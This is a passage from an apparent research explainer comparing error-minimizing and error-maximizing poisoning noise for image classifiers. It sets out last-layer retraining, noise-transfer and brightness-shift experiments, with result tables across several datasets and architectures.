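This is stronger evidence of a difference than relabelling because both poisons are tested with the same procedure and the same amount of clean data, without labels from a surrogate. It also distinguishes the features a network has learned from how its last layer uses them. Both victim networks misclassify nearly everything, but one has learned useful features that its last layer uses incorrectly, while the other has learned few useful features.

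Choosing the best epoch doesn't create the gap. It can only raise the error-minimizing figure, and the error-maximizing victim still reaches nearly 70% with its final-epoch weights. But the best-epoch figure can be misleading about where the features come from. Random noise contains no features of any class, yet its victim reaches 66.79% because the network learns from the photographs in the first few epochs, before the noise dominates training. That victim's features then deteriorate, while features learned under the error-maximizing poison keep improving even as ordinary test accuracy falls below chance. This continued improvement is what one would expect if the network learns real features from the noise itself, and it is the experiment's strongest evidence for Fowl's explanation.

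The difference holds for all four architectures, though its size varies. The vision transformer gained 12 points over its baseline from sample-wise error-minimizing data, so that poison doesn't always reduce a network to random features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also ran the test on other datasets with a ResNet-18:

| Dataset | Untrained (%) | Error-minimizing, sample-wise (%) | Error-maximizing (%) |
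|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 32.05 | 26.76 | 87.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.13 | 16.12 | 44.37 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 3.64 | 8.44 | 20.22 |

The ImageNet comparison is unequal because the error-minimizing noise had a budget of 16/255 and the error-maximizing noise had 8/255. On CIFAR-100 the budgets match, and training on error-minimizing poisons doubles the baseline, so the network again learns something.

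An accuracy of 70% is also well below a clean network's. In Fowl's partial-coverage tests, training from scratch on only 5,000 clean images gave 82.30%. Anyone with that many clean images would do better to discard the poisoned ones, so retraining the last layer is useful for diagnosis but not as a defence.

The test also can't show whether the loss direction is responsible, because only the error-maximizing noise came from a fully trained surrogate, which had learned real features. Robust error-minimizing noise gives 41.02%, but its surrogate was also still learning. Hypocritical perturbations would help separate the effect of loss direction from that of surrogate training, but the test included neither them nor the untargeted error-maximizing poison.

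Error-minimizing noise leaves useful content in the image, since contrastive learning can still extract good features from this kind of data. Ordinary training with labels doesn't learn those features.

These results also complicate the mutual information account of Zhu and colleagues. In the last-layer test, networks trained on error-maximizing noise have much better features than those trained on error-minimizing noise, even though error-maximizing noise lowers mutual information more. A network can represent a clean cat and a cat with frog-like noise very differently and still have good features for both animals. Mutual information seems to track how badly the victim performs, rather than how well it would perform with a new last layer.

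### Victims that classify by the noise

The best evidence for a common mechanism comes from tests of which part of a poisoned image determines the prediction. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* took noise made for test images and showed it to ResNet-18 victims, first alone and then on a photograph from a different class:

| Error-minimizing noise | Noise alone: predicts the noise's class (%) | On another photograph: predicts the noise's class (%) | On another photograph: predicts the photograph's class (%) |
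|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-wise | 99.98 | 99.91 | 0.00 |
| Class-wise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.00 |

A victim network shown a photograph of a ship with sample-wise dog noise classifies it as a dog essentially every time. When the researchers added uniform random noise of up to 32/255, four times the poison's budget, to the sample-wise noise alone, without a photograph, the victim still predicted the noise's class 89.38% of the time. With autoregressive noise, which overrode the content of photographs just as reliably, that rate fell to 12.65%.

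That experiment didn't include error-maximizing noise, but a related test covers both families. The victim network trains on poisoned images with every pixel shifted down or up by half the brightness scale, then classifies held-out poisoned images without the shift. Most of what a network learns from the shifted photographs doesn't carry over to unshifted ones, so high accuracy means it relies on the noise.

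| Dataset | Shift | Clean data (%) | Error-minimizing, sample-wise (%) | Error-maximizing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Down | 49.08 | 97.85 | 99.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | Up | 42.12 | 100.0 | 99.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | Down | 42.15 | 100.0 | 97.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Up | 29.02 | 100.0 | 76.02 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Down | 30.63 | 99.99 | 98.85 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Up | 20.28 | 99.27 | 85.22 |

On CIFAR-10, both victims classify almost entirely by the noise. On the datasets with more classes, error-maximizing noise is a little less dependable, but it still raises accuracy far above what clean data gives. The poisons are alike in that each gives the network a pattern that predicts the label better than the photograph does.

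This is compatible with the last-layer results. The shift test shows that the victim relies on the noise, while retraining the last layer shows whether the victim learned anything about real images from it. Frog-like noise resembles something in clean photographs of frogs, so a network that relies on it learns a usable frog detector but attaches the wrong label to it. Error-minimizing noise seems to resemble nothing in clean photographs, so a network that relies on it has nothing to detect when the noise is gone.

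Results from a defence in the same paper also suggest a difference. The victim uses an adversarially trained two-layer network to compute noise, then adds it to each poisoned image. On error-maximizing data, noise that increased this network's loss raised the victim's accuracy from 14.23% to 28.74%, while noise that decreased the loss raised it to 63.99%. This would make sense if the images need to be moved back towards their true class. But the two-layer network was itself trained on poisoned images, so it is unclear what its noise contains, and the paper doesn't report results for loss-decreasing noise on error-minimizing data.

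Moving error-maximizing noise onto other photographs would be a more direct check. If Fowl's explanation is right, the victim should classify a ship with noise from a poisoned cat image as a cat, while a network trained on clean data should classify it as a frog. Error-minimizing noise from a cat image should also make the victim classify the ship as a cat, but it should affect the clean network much less.
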